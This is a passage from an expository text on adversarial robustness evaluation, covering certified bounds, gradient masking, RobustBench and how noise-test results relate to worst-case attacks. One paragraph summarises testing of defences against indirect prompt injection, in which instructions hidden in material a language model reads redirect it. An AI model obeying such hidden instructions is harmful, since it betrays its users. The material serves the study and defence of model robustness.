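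These ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose an input may lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, two units in the first layer both pass it on unchanged, and the second layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two units as if they could vary separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over the layers. According to Melis and colleagues, certified training makes networks easier to verify but often reduces their accuracy on clean data, while adversarial training often gives better clean accuracy but produces networks that are hard to verify. Recent methods, including theirs, combine the two.

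### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on one input, because it finds a permitted change that makes the model err. When an attack fails, either no such change exists or the search missed it, so attack results give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, because each one proves that no permitted change to an input alters the output, and some inputs without a certificate may also be robust.

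Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test inputs right. One attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 950. A better attack makes it misclassify 700, including the same 300, and a verifier certifies 180 of the remaining 250 as robust.

| Inputs | Number | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 950 | 95% |
| Still right after the first attack | 650 | 65% |
| Still right after the better attack | 250 | 25% |
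| Right and certified | 180 | 18% |

The true robust accuracy on these inputs is between 18% and 25%. Someone who ran only the first attack might have reported 65%. The remaining uncertainty comes from 70 inputs that nobody has broken or certified, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can reduce that number.

Attacks also need to be combined input by input, so that an input counts as safe only if no attack breaks it. Carlini and colleagues ask for this calculation. If the better attack had missed 20 of the inputs that the first one broke, the two together would have broken 720, and the upper bound would be 23%. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), PGD broke 3,148 inputs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. APGD, a refined version of PGD, broke the same inputs and 194 more.

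Researchers use the two bounds to check each other. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, reports accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier could certify. If an attack succeeds on a certified input, either the proof or the code contains a mistake, or the computer's rounded arithmetic differs from the exact mathematics in a way that invalidates the certificate.

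Certified accuracy can be fairly high when the limit on changes is small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) cites 78.1% as the highest share of CIFAR-10 test images that a model classified correctly and that were certified robust to changes of size up to 0.141. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only a specific set of examples and don't establish what happens on others. As estimates for new inputs from the same source, the 18% and 25% in the example above each have a sampling error of a little over one percentage point.

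### Defences that hid their gradients

The 65% and 25% figures are invented, but many published defences did far worse. A common reason was gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that attacks rely on, but most of the harmful changes to the input still work.

Suppose the wearable's maker rounds every pulse reading to the nearest 0.1 before the network receives it. A tiny change in a reading then usually leaves the rounded value, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in and appears to fail. But a change of 0.3 still shifts the rounded reading by 0.3, so the man can do almost as much harm as before.

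The attacker can adapt to the defence in several ways. He can apply the rounding when he computes the estimate but ignore it when he computes the gradient. He can approximate the gradient from many trial inputs instead of computing it directly. He can also attack a similar model that lacks the rounding and use the same altered inputs against the defended model, since alterations that fool one model often fool another.

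In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and adapted attacks circumvented all seven, according to the history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Later researchers broke all thirteen defences they selected from 2018 to 2020. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of broken defences from leading publications at more than 50. Carlini and colleagues say the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, which is one reason they ask researchers to release their code and trained models.

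They mainly ask researchers to attack their own defence with methods designed against it. Standard attacks with standard settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences. Researchers who trained a model against one attack should also test it with others, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

Carlini and colleagues also list sanity checks that can expose a faulty attack. Many repeated steps should work better than a single step, a larger limit should never help the defender, and doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. Gradient-free attacks should seldom succeed where white-box gradient attacks fail, because they use less information. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the limit is very large, so if the man may change the pulse readings by any amount and the attack still fails on 60% of windows, the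 attack is broken. Random noise of the permitted size is another check. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the best defences do not pass them all.

### RobustBench

Attacks designed for one defence take time to develop and are hard to compare, so Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around a fixed procedure called AutoAttack. It runs two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, then an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and finally one that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed on.

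A fixed attack procedure is reliable only for models that don't interfere with how the attack works. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Even with these exclusions, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. On one model, its gradient-free attack did much better than its gradient attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran the gradient-free attack from 30 random starts instead of the standard one, the model's measured robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

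For CIFAR-10, the usual threat model lets the attacker change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. An ordinary network on the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. A network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2018 reached a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and by November 2020 the best entry on RobustBench had reached 65.87%. Several published defences scored below 1%.

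*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the standings in July 2026. The table's last column shows the best clean accuracy of any model without adversarial training.

| Images | Limit | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its clean accuracy | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

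The comparison with the best ordinary models exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because those models often have different designs. Adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of identical design by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024.

These robust accuracies are upper bounds. They also depend heavily on training for the threat model being tested. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

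RobustBench ranks models separately on common corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C. The score for that ranking is a plain average over corruption types and severities, with no search for worst-case perturbations.

### Adaptive evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Standard attacks still fail against some new defences. One recent type of defence adds dummy classes to a classifier's output. AutoAttack counts any output other than the right class as a success, so it pushes inputs towards the dummy classes, which does the defender no harm. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concludes that standard tests seriously overestimate the robustness of such defences and proposes an attack that accounts for the dummy classes.

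Better attacks can also lower the score of a model that has not changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) considers an attacker who may alter only a few pixels, at most 100 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet photograph. Its new attack was 1.8 to 13.9 percentage points stronger on ImageNet than an established one when both were allowed 10,000 steps. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack software can invalidate robustness claims, including those that regulators may rely on, and presents AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks.

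Some privacy defences try to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training data by changing the gradients used in the reconstruction. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers tested these defences with fixed attacks and so repeated an error familiar from research on adversarial examples.

For language models, the definition of the test is in dispute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "largely unsolved", and consider language models a harder case. An attacker may write any text, so there is no natural limit on the size of a change. Harmful output has no formal definition, so deciding whether an attack has succeeded often takes judgement. Automated searches also work less well on text than on images, and people still find attacks that they miss.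 A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier.

Adapting the attack to the defence usually helps here too, though less consistently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences of a Google language model against three attacks each, all using instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The adapted attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations. The fixed attack did better in the other eight, so a careful tester runs both and counts the result that is worse for the defence.

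### Worst-case fog and snow

The changes in a perturbation set need not be small. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned weather effects like those of ImageNet-C into attacks. Graphics programs draw artificial fog from random parameters, but they used an optimiser to set these parameters so that the classifier would err. Their snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes in the same way. The optimiser often made the flakes fainter, and this light snow exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snowfall. Random versions of the same attacks hardly affected the classifiers, so a good result on random fog does not show that a classifier is robust to optimised fog.

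Their test suite, ImageNet-UA, contains six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on: fog, snow, elastic warping, a textured noise pattern, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes. For each attack, a model's score is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved)

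A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as models trained against that specific attack. The mUAR is the average score over the six attacks. The table shows four of the models, trained on 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ attacks | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
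| Against ℓ2 attacks, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small changes tripled mUAR, which measures robustness to unfamiliar attacks, from 14.0 to 42.3. Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4 to 32 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks by 16 points but lowered mUAR by more than 10. Even the best of these models reached only about half the accuracy that training against each attack would have given.

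### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

Critics of norm balls say that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small in this sense. A malware author can rewrite most of a file as long as it still works. The man with the wearable could replace his pulse signal with a recording of a real run. That change is far larger than 0.3 standard deviations, but a check that looks only for implausible pulse signals would accept it.

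In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues object that the size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it alters an image's meaning. They start from a photograph of a rose hip and make four changes to it, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave it a picture of a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else. A limit large enough to include the first three would also require a model to label the fourth picture a rose hip. The usual limit for ImageNet is sixty times smaller and excludes all four.

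One proposed measure of a change to an image is how far it moves the image towards another class. For each direction that leads to a different class, the measure divides the distance moved in that direction by the distance to the point where the class changes. If another class begins 10 units away and the change covers 2 of them, the ratio is 0.2. The threat is the largest of these ratios. In practice, the dangerous directions are estimated from training images of other classes, so the measure depends on how well those images represent their classes.

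Defenders of norm balls concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", and Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. They defend norm balls because everybody can apply the same precise definition, so results are comparable and claims can be refuted. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models.

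That last argument is sound for any attacker who can make every change in the norm ball, such as the man who writes directly to the pulse channel. It is weaker for a customer who can only loosen the strap or shake his wrist. He cannot adjust 512 readings one by one, so the insurer learns little about his chances from a successful PGD attack on the model.

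## What a failed noise test says about attacks

Suppose the heart-rate model fails a benign stress test, and the insurer wants to know whether the man with the modified wearable could cause the same error. He could if the test used a change that he is allowed to make. If the change was larger than he is allowed to make, the answer depends on the shape of the error set.

### Failures inside the perturbation set

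If a test changes a clean input in a way the threat model permits, and the model gets the result wrong, the model is not robust at that input, because an attacker could make the same change. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) states this rule for a region around an input: if the model's prediction changes anywhere in the region, an adversarial perturbation exists.

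The insurer's threat model allowed each pulse reading to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. In MuViS-C, the two weakest biases raise the pulse channel by 0.15 and 0.30, so both are inside the perturbation set. The 18 stronger biases are outside it, as are all faults on the other five channels. Even the weakest random noise almost never falls inside it. If that noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.15, each reading has a 95% chance of changing by less than 0.3, but all 512 readings in a window stay within that limit in fewer than one window in ten billion.

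The rule applies to single windows, so the tester needs to know which windows failed, and an average error over the whole test set does not show this. If 4% of windows fail under one of the two permitted biases, adversarial robustness is at most 96%. Under the insurer's threat model, an error counts as a failure only if it raises the estimate to at least 140.

A failure outside the perturbation set does not refute a claim of robustness inside it. Most tests with Gaussian noise on images use noise that falls outside the set. When colour values range from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes about three in four of them by more than 8/255, the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

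### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford and colleagues connect errors in large noise to errors close to the clean input. They start with a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. Its decision boundary is flat, so the error set around a clean input is a half-space, that is, everything on the far side of the boundary. Let *d* be the distance from the clean input to the boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the input across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are. The classifier errs when this number exceeds *d*, so its error rate in noise is

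μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

In their example, a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

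With only three input values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and errors would come from unusually large draws. With 3,072 values the noise is much longer, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and so doesn't cause errors. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads straight to the boundary.

A window of the wearable's data also contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number makes a linear heart-rate model overestimate by more than 10 beats per minute in 1% of noisy copies of a window. Then some change to that window with an ℓ2 norm of 0.23 also causes an overestimate that large. But the man may be unable to make that change, because it may involve all six channels and he controls only one.

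Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger the smallest harmful change becomes when an attacker can use only *m* of the *n* dimensions of the input space, chosen at random. For a linear classifier, it becomes about √(n/m) times as large. This factor is about √n when *m* = 1, where the attacker has a single random direction, which is ordinary noise, but only 10 when the attacker has 1% of the dimensions.

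If the pulse channel were 512 dimensions chosen at random from the 3,072, the factor would be √6, or about 2.4, and the man would need a change of size 0.57. That is 0.025 standard deviations per reading if he spreads it evenly over the 512 readings, a twelfth of what the insurer's checks let through. He would probably need less, because the pulse channel carries more information about heart rate than randomly chosen dimensions would.

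These figures are for an error of 10 beats per minute. Raising the estimate from 65 to 140 takes a much larger change.

### Do networks behave like linear models?

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √(n/m) relation still holds, within constant factors, if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the size of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, with a larger ball meaning a flatter boundary.

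They then tested the relation on four image classifiers, using 1,000 random images for each. When the attack could use between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the changes it needed were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. In another demonstration, the attack could only combine copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different sizes and positions. These patterns are not a random choice of dimensions, but the attack still found an imperceptible change that made the network label the image a pineapple.

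Ford and colleagues tested the formula for *d*. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models trained normally or on noise, and for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Most images lay close to the line expected for a linear model. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer to clean images than one would expect from the error rates in noise.

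The measured distances are upper bounds, and the search stopped at a distance of 1, so any larger departures from the predicted line would not appear. The adversarially trained model departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. For a model trained against attacks, failing a noise test may therefore make the nearest error seem closer than it is.

The prediction can also be inaccurate for individual images. When σ was 0.08, an ImageNet model misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as miniature poodles. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. An attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, where the model classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based only on the poodle errors would therefore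 have overstated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about ten.

### Later tests of the linear approximation

Later research broadly supports the idea that networks are close to linear near ordinary inputs, but a linear approximation gets worse with distance. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, found that such an approximation predicted a network's outputs well over the distances at which adversarial examples typically occur, including for recent robust models. The approximation was less accurate along the path of an attack than along random directions.

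Han and colleagues used a network's linear approximation at the clean image to calculate its error rate in noise without sampling. Counting errors directly took about 10,000 noisy copies of each image before the estimate settled. For a boundary with a simple quadratic shape, they proved that the possible error of the linear estimate grows with the noise level and the curvature. They therefore added a second estimator for larger noise, where an approximation made at the clean image becomes unreliable.

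Adversarial training seems to make networks more linear close to each image. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports departures from linearity about a hundred times smaller for robustly trained models than for an ordinary one. These measurements cover only a small box around each image, while Gaussian noise reaches much farther. A boundary can be nearly flat inside the box and bend outside it, so this finding is compatible with the result of Ford and colleagues, whose adversarially trained model fitted the linear prediction worst.

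How flat a boundary looks also depends on the direction. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, shows slices through one network's input space around a single image. The boundary is flat in one slice and strongly curved in others, and in a slice along two random directions it is very far from the image. The linear formula is therefore a good approximation for typical cases, but a tester who needs the distance for a particular input still has to run an attack.

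Even untrained networks can have errors close to clean inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that small adversarial changes exist for fully connected networks with random weights.

### A theorem about noisy inputs

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the shape of the error set. The theorem is that, of all sets that Gaussian noise hits with a given probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance in every direction. It is related to the fact that, of all shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest perimeter.

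Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around a clean input, and let μ be the share of noisy inputs that fall in the error set E. If μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy input to E ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when E is a half-space. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of all the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever classifier produced the errors.

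The theorem bounds the distance from *noisy* inputs to the nearest error, not the distance from the clean input, even though its right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier is right on every input within 5.71 of a clean image with 3,072 values, and wrong on everything beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is then only 0.17 from an error, which is within the theorem's bound, but the clean image is 5.71 away, about 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts. For clean images, the evidence is the measured fit to that formula, which no theorem guarantees for every classifier.

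Ford and colleagues compared networks with the bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from each copy to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For five models, the median distances were already close to the largest that the theorem permits. In models like these, the distance from noisy images to errors can hardly increase unless the error rate in noise falls. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing that error rate.

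The theorem could apply directly to an attacker whose starting point is already noisy. For example, the man with the wearable starts from a noisy point if tonight's pulse readings are clean readings plus Gaussian noise. But real sensor noise may not be Gaussian, and he would still have to find the nearby error.

### A check on defences that had already failed

A noise test can also expose false claims of robustness. Suppose a defence doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.46, while the boundary stays roughly flat. The error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 should then fall from 1% to about two in a million. If it does not fall, the defence has probably not moved the errors farther away.

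Ford and colleagues ran this check on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a trained network, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. The defences had looked strong because they obscured the gradients that attacks rely on, but a noise test uses no gradients. Ford and colleagues argue that the defences' designers could have discovered the problem with this simple test.

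The check takes little compute, and its results agreed with the attack results. But all of the defences tested were already known to fail, so the experiment does not show how often a sound defence would fail the check.

### A digit classifier that breaks the pattern

At least one model with a real gain in robustness would have failed the noise test. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made it more robust to small changes in the images. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model on noisy images. Each row of the table gives accuracy.

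| Test images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The model probably learned to threshold its input. Most pixels in these images are almost black or almost white. If a network rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 has no effect, because a 0 becomes at most 0.3 and a 1 at least 0.7. Gaussian noise has no such limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of the pixels across 0.5, or about 37 of the 784 in an MNIST image.

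The MNIST model shows how a failure in noise can be misleading. It thresholds pixel values, which works because the values lie far from the threshold. As a result, the network's output barely changes near each clean image but changes sharply farther out, which violates the assumption of linearity. Such a model can make many errors in large noise without having any close to the clean image.

### Faults that are not Gaussian noise

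Other kinds of random noise often give a similar relation. By the central limit theorem, a weighted sum of many small, independent errors is approximately Gaussian, even if the individual errors are not. Han and colleagues use this to extend their formula to other noise that is independent for each input value. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives bounds for noise spread over all pixels, noise concentrated in a few, and Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Its predictions for uniform noise closely matched measurements of the image classifier VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images.

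Their formulas also cover cases where noise and attacks hardly differ. If a classifier uses only one input value, the problem has one dimension. The largest harmless change is then about the same size for random noise as for an attack, where size means the most that any single value changes. The factor of √n disappears, so a failure under noise no longer implies that a much smaller harmful change exists.

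The location of the noise can also matter. In another test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels. The bounds approximately held across 30,000 images, but some images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than predicted. White pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the features the classifier uses. The derivation assumed that the decision boundary faces a random direction, unrelated to which pixels receive noise.

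Sensor faults depart much further from this assumption. A bias adds the same amount to all 512 pulse readings, so it moves the input along one fixed direction. Suppose a linear heart-rate model first fails at a bias of 1.5 standard deviations, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 × √512, or about 34. If that direction is no more harmful than a typical random one, the nearest error is about 34/√3072 = 0.6 away. If the bias points straight at the boundary, the nearest error is 34 away. The failed test alone does not distinguish these cases, but a gradient would, because it gives the direction in which the model is most sensitive.

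Fog and contrast changes in photographs have a similar structure. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on severe versions of both, so failing those tests is weak evidence that a model is unusually easy to attack with small changes.

### One research problem or two?

Ford and colleagues concluded from their results that errors on corrupted images already imply that a model is not secure. By the containment rule, this is true for an attacker who may add the same corruption. For an attacker limited to small changes, the conclusion depends on the approximate linearity that the MNIST model lacked. Ford and colleagues also recommended that researchers who propose defences report accuracy under distribution shift, which is much easier to measure than adversarial robustness.

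Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to image features that help prediction but that people cannot perceive. In a response later in 2019, Justin Gilmer, one of Ford's co-authors, and Dan Hendrycks, a creator of ImageNet-C, saw this as a special case of the familiar problem that models rely on superficial correlations in their training data and fail when a shift breaks them. On this view, an attack is a search for the worst shift. They cited an experiment in which models classified ImageNet photographs after a filter had removed all but very fine detail. The models got half of them right, though the filtered images looked plain grey to people.

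They concluded that research on attacks should join research on distribution shift, with harder and more varied tests and less attention to small norm-bounded changes. They argued that attackers will find errors to exploit as long as models fail under shift.

Ilyas and colleagues agreed that norm-bounded changes are only a small part of what models should withstand, and welcomed the experiment as support for their own thesis. But they disagreed about how researchers had understood failures in noise, replying that most had treated them as defects that would eventually disappear as models improved. If models fail because they use features that do help prediction, better accuracy alone may not fix the problem. Ilyas and colleagues were also asking a different question, whether models rely on the same features as people.

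An experiment with artificial images supports part of each position. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million generated, correctly labelled images to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The network reached 98.75% accuracy, but small attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%, so plentiful clean data and high accuracy had not removed the errors near clean images. When they added Gaussian noise to the training images, accuracy under the same attacks rose to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors involved curves that people also find hard to judge.

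Ford and colleagues had proposed this kind of connection between noise and attacks, but the gain here was much larger than theirs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gain also became harder to achieve with more pixels. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, and doubled the size of the attack to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, even with noise in training. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the space around the training images grows exponentially with the size of the attack and may require ever more data to cover.

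## What a passed noise test says about attacks

Now suppose the heart-rate model passes. The tester takes one window, adds fresh Gaussian noise a thousand times, and gets an acceptable estimate every time. He can use this result to put an upper limit on how often the model fails under this noise. To conclude anything about attacks, he has to know something about the shape of the error set or change how the model produces its answers.

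### The 3/N bound

If the model fails on a share *p* of noisy copies, the chance that N independent copies all pass is (1 − p)^N. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If all N noisy copies pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of noisy copies fail. That is 0.3% after a thousand passes and three in a million after a million. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and for 99.9% confidence it becomes 6.9. If one of the N copies fails, the 95% bound is about 4.7/N.

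The bound holds for any model, but only for the noise distribution the tester sampled from, and only if the samples were independent. Consecutive windows from one wearer resemble each other, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent windows.

The bound also depends on what varied between the draws. Testing a thousand noisy copies of one window bounds the failure rate for that window, while testing one noisy copy of each of a thousand windows bounds the average failure rate across windows. An average of 0.3% could mean that 0.3% of windows fail every time, and an attacker who can recognise those windows only has to wait for one to appear.

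### A margin of ten standard deviations

A simple linear model shows how small a change an attacker may need to cause an error that noise rarely causes. The model multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of either +w or −w and adds the results. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on every input changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation wσ√3072, or about 55wσ. This is small because most of the individual changes cancel. Suppose the model errs only if the sum moves ten of these standard deviations, or about 554wσ, in the wrong direction.

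The chance that noise causes an error is Φ(−10), or about 8 in 10²⁴. A computer that tested a billion noisy copies every second would need about four million years, on average, to find one error.

An attacker who knows the weights avoids the cancelling. He moves every input in its harmful direction by the same amount, *a*, and the sum changes by 3,072wa. To reach 554wσ he needs

a = 10σ ÷ √3072 = 0.18σ

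An attacker needs to change each input value by less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. If the inputs are colour values from 0 to 255 and the standard deviation is 25, that is a change of about 4.5, well within the usual limit of 8 for attacks on CIFAR-10.

An attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs. With a margin of ten standard deviations (10σ), an attacker would have to change each input by 5.8σ if the model had three inputs, but by only 0.026σ for a photograph with 150,528 values. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that linear classifiers resist random noise better as the number of inputs rises, and that most neural networks used in practice also fail only under very strong noise. A good score under noise may therefore be due in large part to the number of inputs.

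No feasible test could show that the margin is ten standard deviations. The next table shows what a run of passes establishes with 95% confidence if the tester knows that the model is linear with equal weights. It uses the linear distance formula from the discussion of failed tests. The last two columns give a lower bound on the change per input that an attacker would need.

| Passes, no failures | Failure rate at most | Distance to nearest error at least | Change if he controls all 3,072 inputs | Change if he controls 512 |
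|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.7σ | 0.05σ | 0.30σ |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 4.5σ | 0.08σ | 0.49σ |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 5.4σ | 0.10σ | 0.59σ |

A hundred thousand times as much testing only doubles the guaranteed distance. Still, the last column is fairly encouraging for the insurer, whose checks let through changes of up to 0.3 to each of the 512 pulse readings. If the model is linear with equal weights, a million passes in noise with σ = 0.62 would rule out a successful attack within that limit. But equal weights are unlikely, since the pulse channel is more informative about heart rate than skin temperature is. And anyone who knows that a model is linear can calculate the distance from its weights without any test.

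### Random changes and chosen changes of the same size

The noise in this example was larger than the attack. Random changes drawn from the attacker's own perturbation set are still a much weaker test than the attack itself. If a tester moves each input by an independent random amount between −ε and ε, the sum in the linear model has a standard deviation of wε√3072 ÷ √3, or 32wε. An attacker who moves every input by the full ε changes the sum by 3,072wε, or 96 standard deviations. The model would need a margin of 96 standard deviations to withstand this attack, but a million passes establish a margin of about 4.5.

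Unequal weights reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 100 of the inputs had any weight, that advantage would fall from 96 to 17, which is still far more than random testing can establish.

Trained networks show the same kind of gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image classifiers. The table gives three of its CIFAR-10 results, all for ResNet-18 networks. The random changes are uniform and reach 0.03 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255. The column for random changes counts only images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered.

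| Training | Clean accuracy | Right under random changes | Right under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The model trained on noise and the model trained on attacks differ in accuracy by half a percentage point under random changes and by 46 points under attack. A buyer who saw only the noise scores would have had little reason to prefer either for security. They would probably have chosen the noise-trained model for its better clean accuracy, but AutoAttack defeats that model on every image.

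### A pocket of errors next to the input

For a linear model, more passes at least push the nearest error farther away. For an arbitrary classifier, they guarantee no distance at all.

Suppose a classifier is right everywhere except inside a ball of radius σ, whose nearest point is 0.01σ from a clean input with 3,072 values. A noisy copy of the input has less than a 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ chance of landing in the ball, because noisy copies lie about 55σ from the input, in directions spread over 3,072 dimensions. A test of a billion noisy copies would almost certainly find no failure, but an attacker could cause one by changing the input by just over 0.01σ.

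A classifier can even have an error at a single point arbitrarily close to the clean input and still have a failure rate of exactly zero under Gaussian noise. The isoperimetric inequality does not rule this out, because it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain pockets like this. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, cite theory and experiments that attribute adversarial examples to low-dimensional regions of small volume. Ford and colleagues found that most errors near clean images lay about where a flat boundary would put them, so pockets aren't needed to explain them. The *PRBench* scores fit either view, since even the linear model, whose boundary is flat, can do very well in noise and fail under attack.

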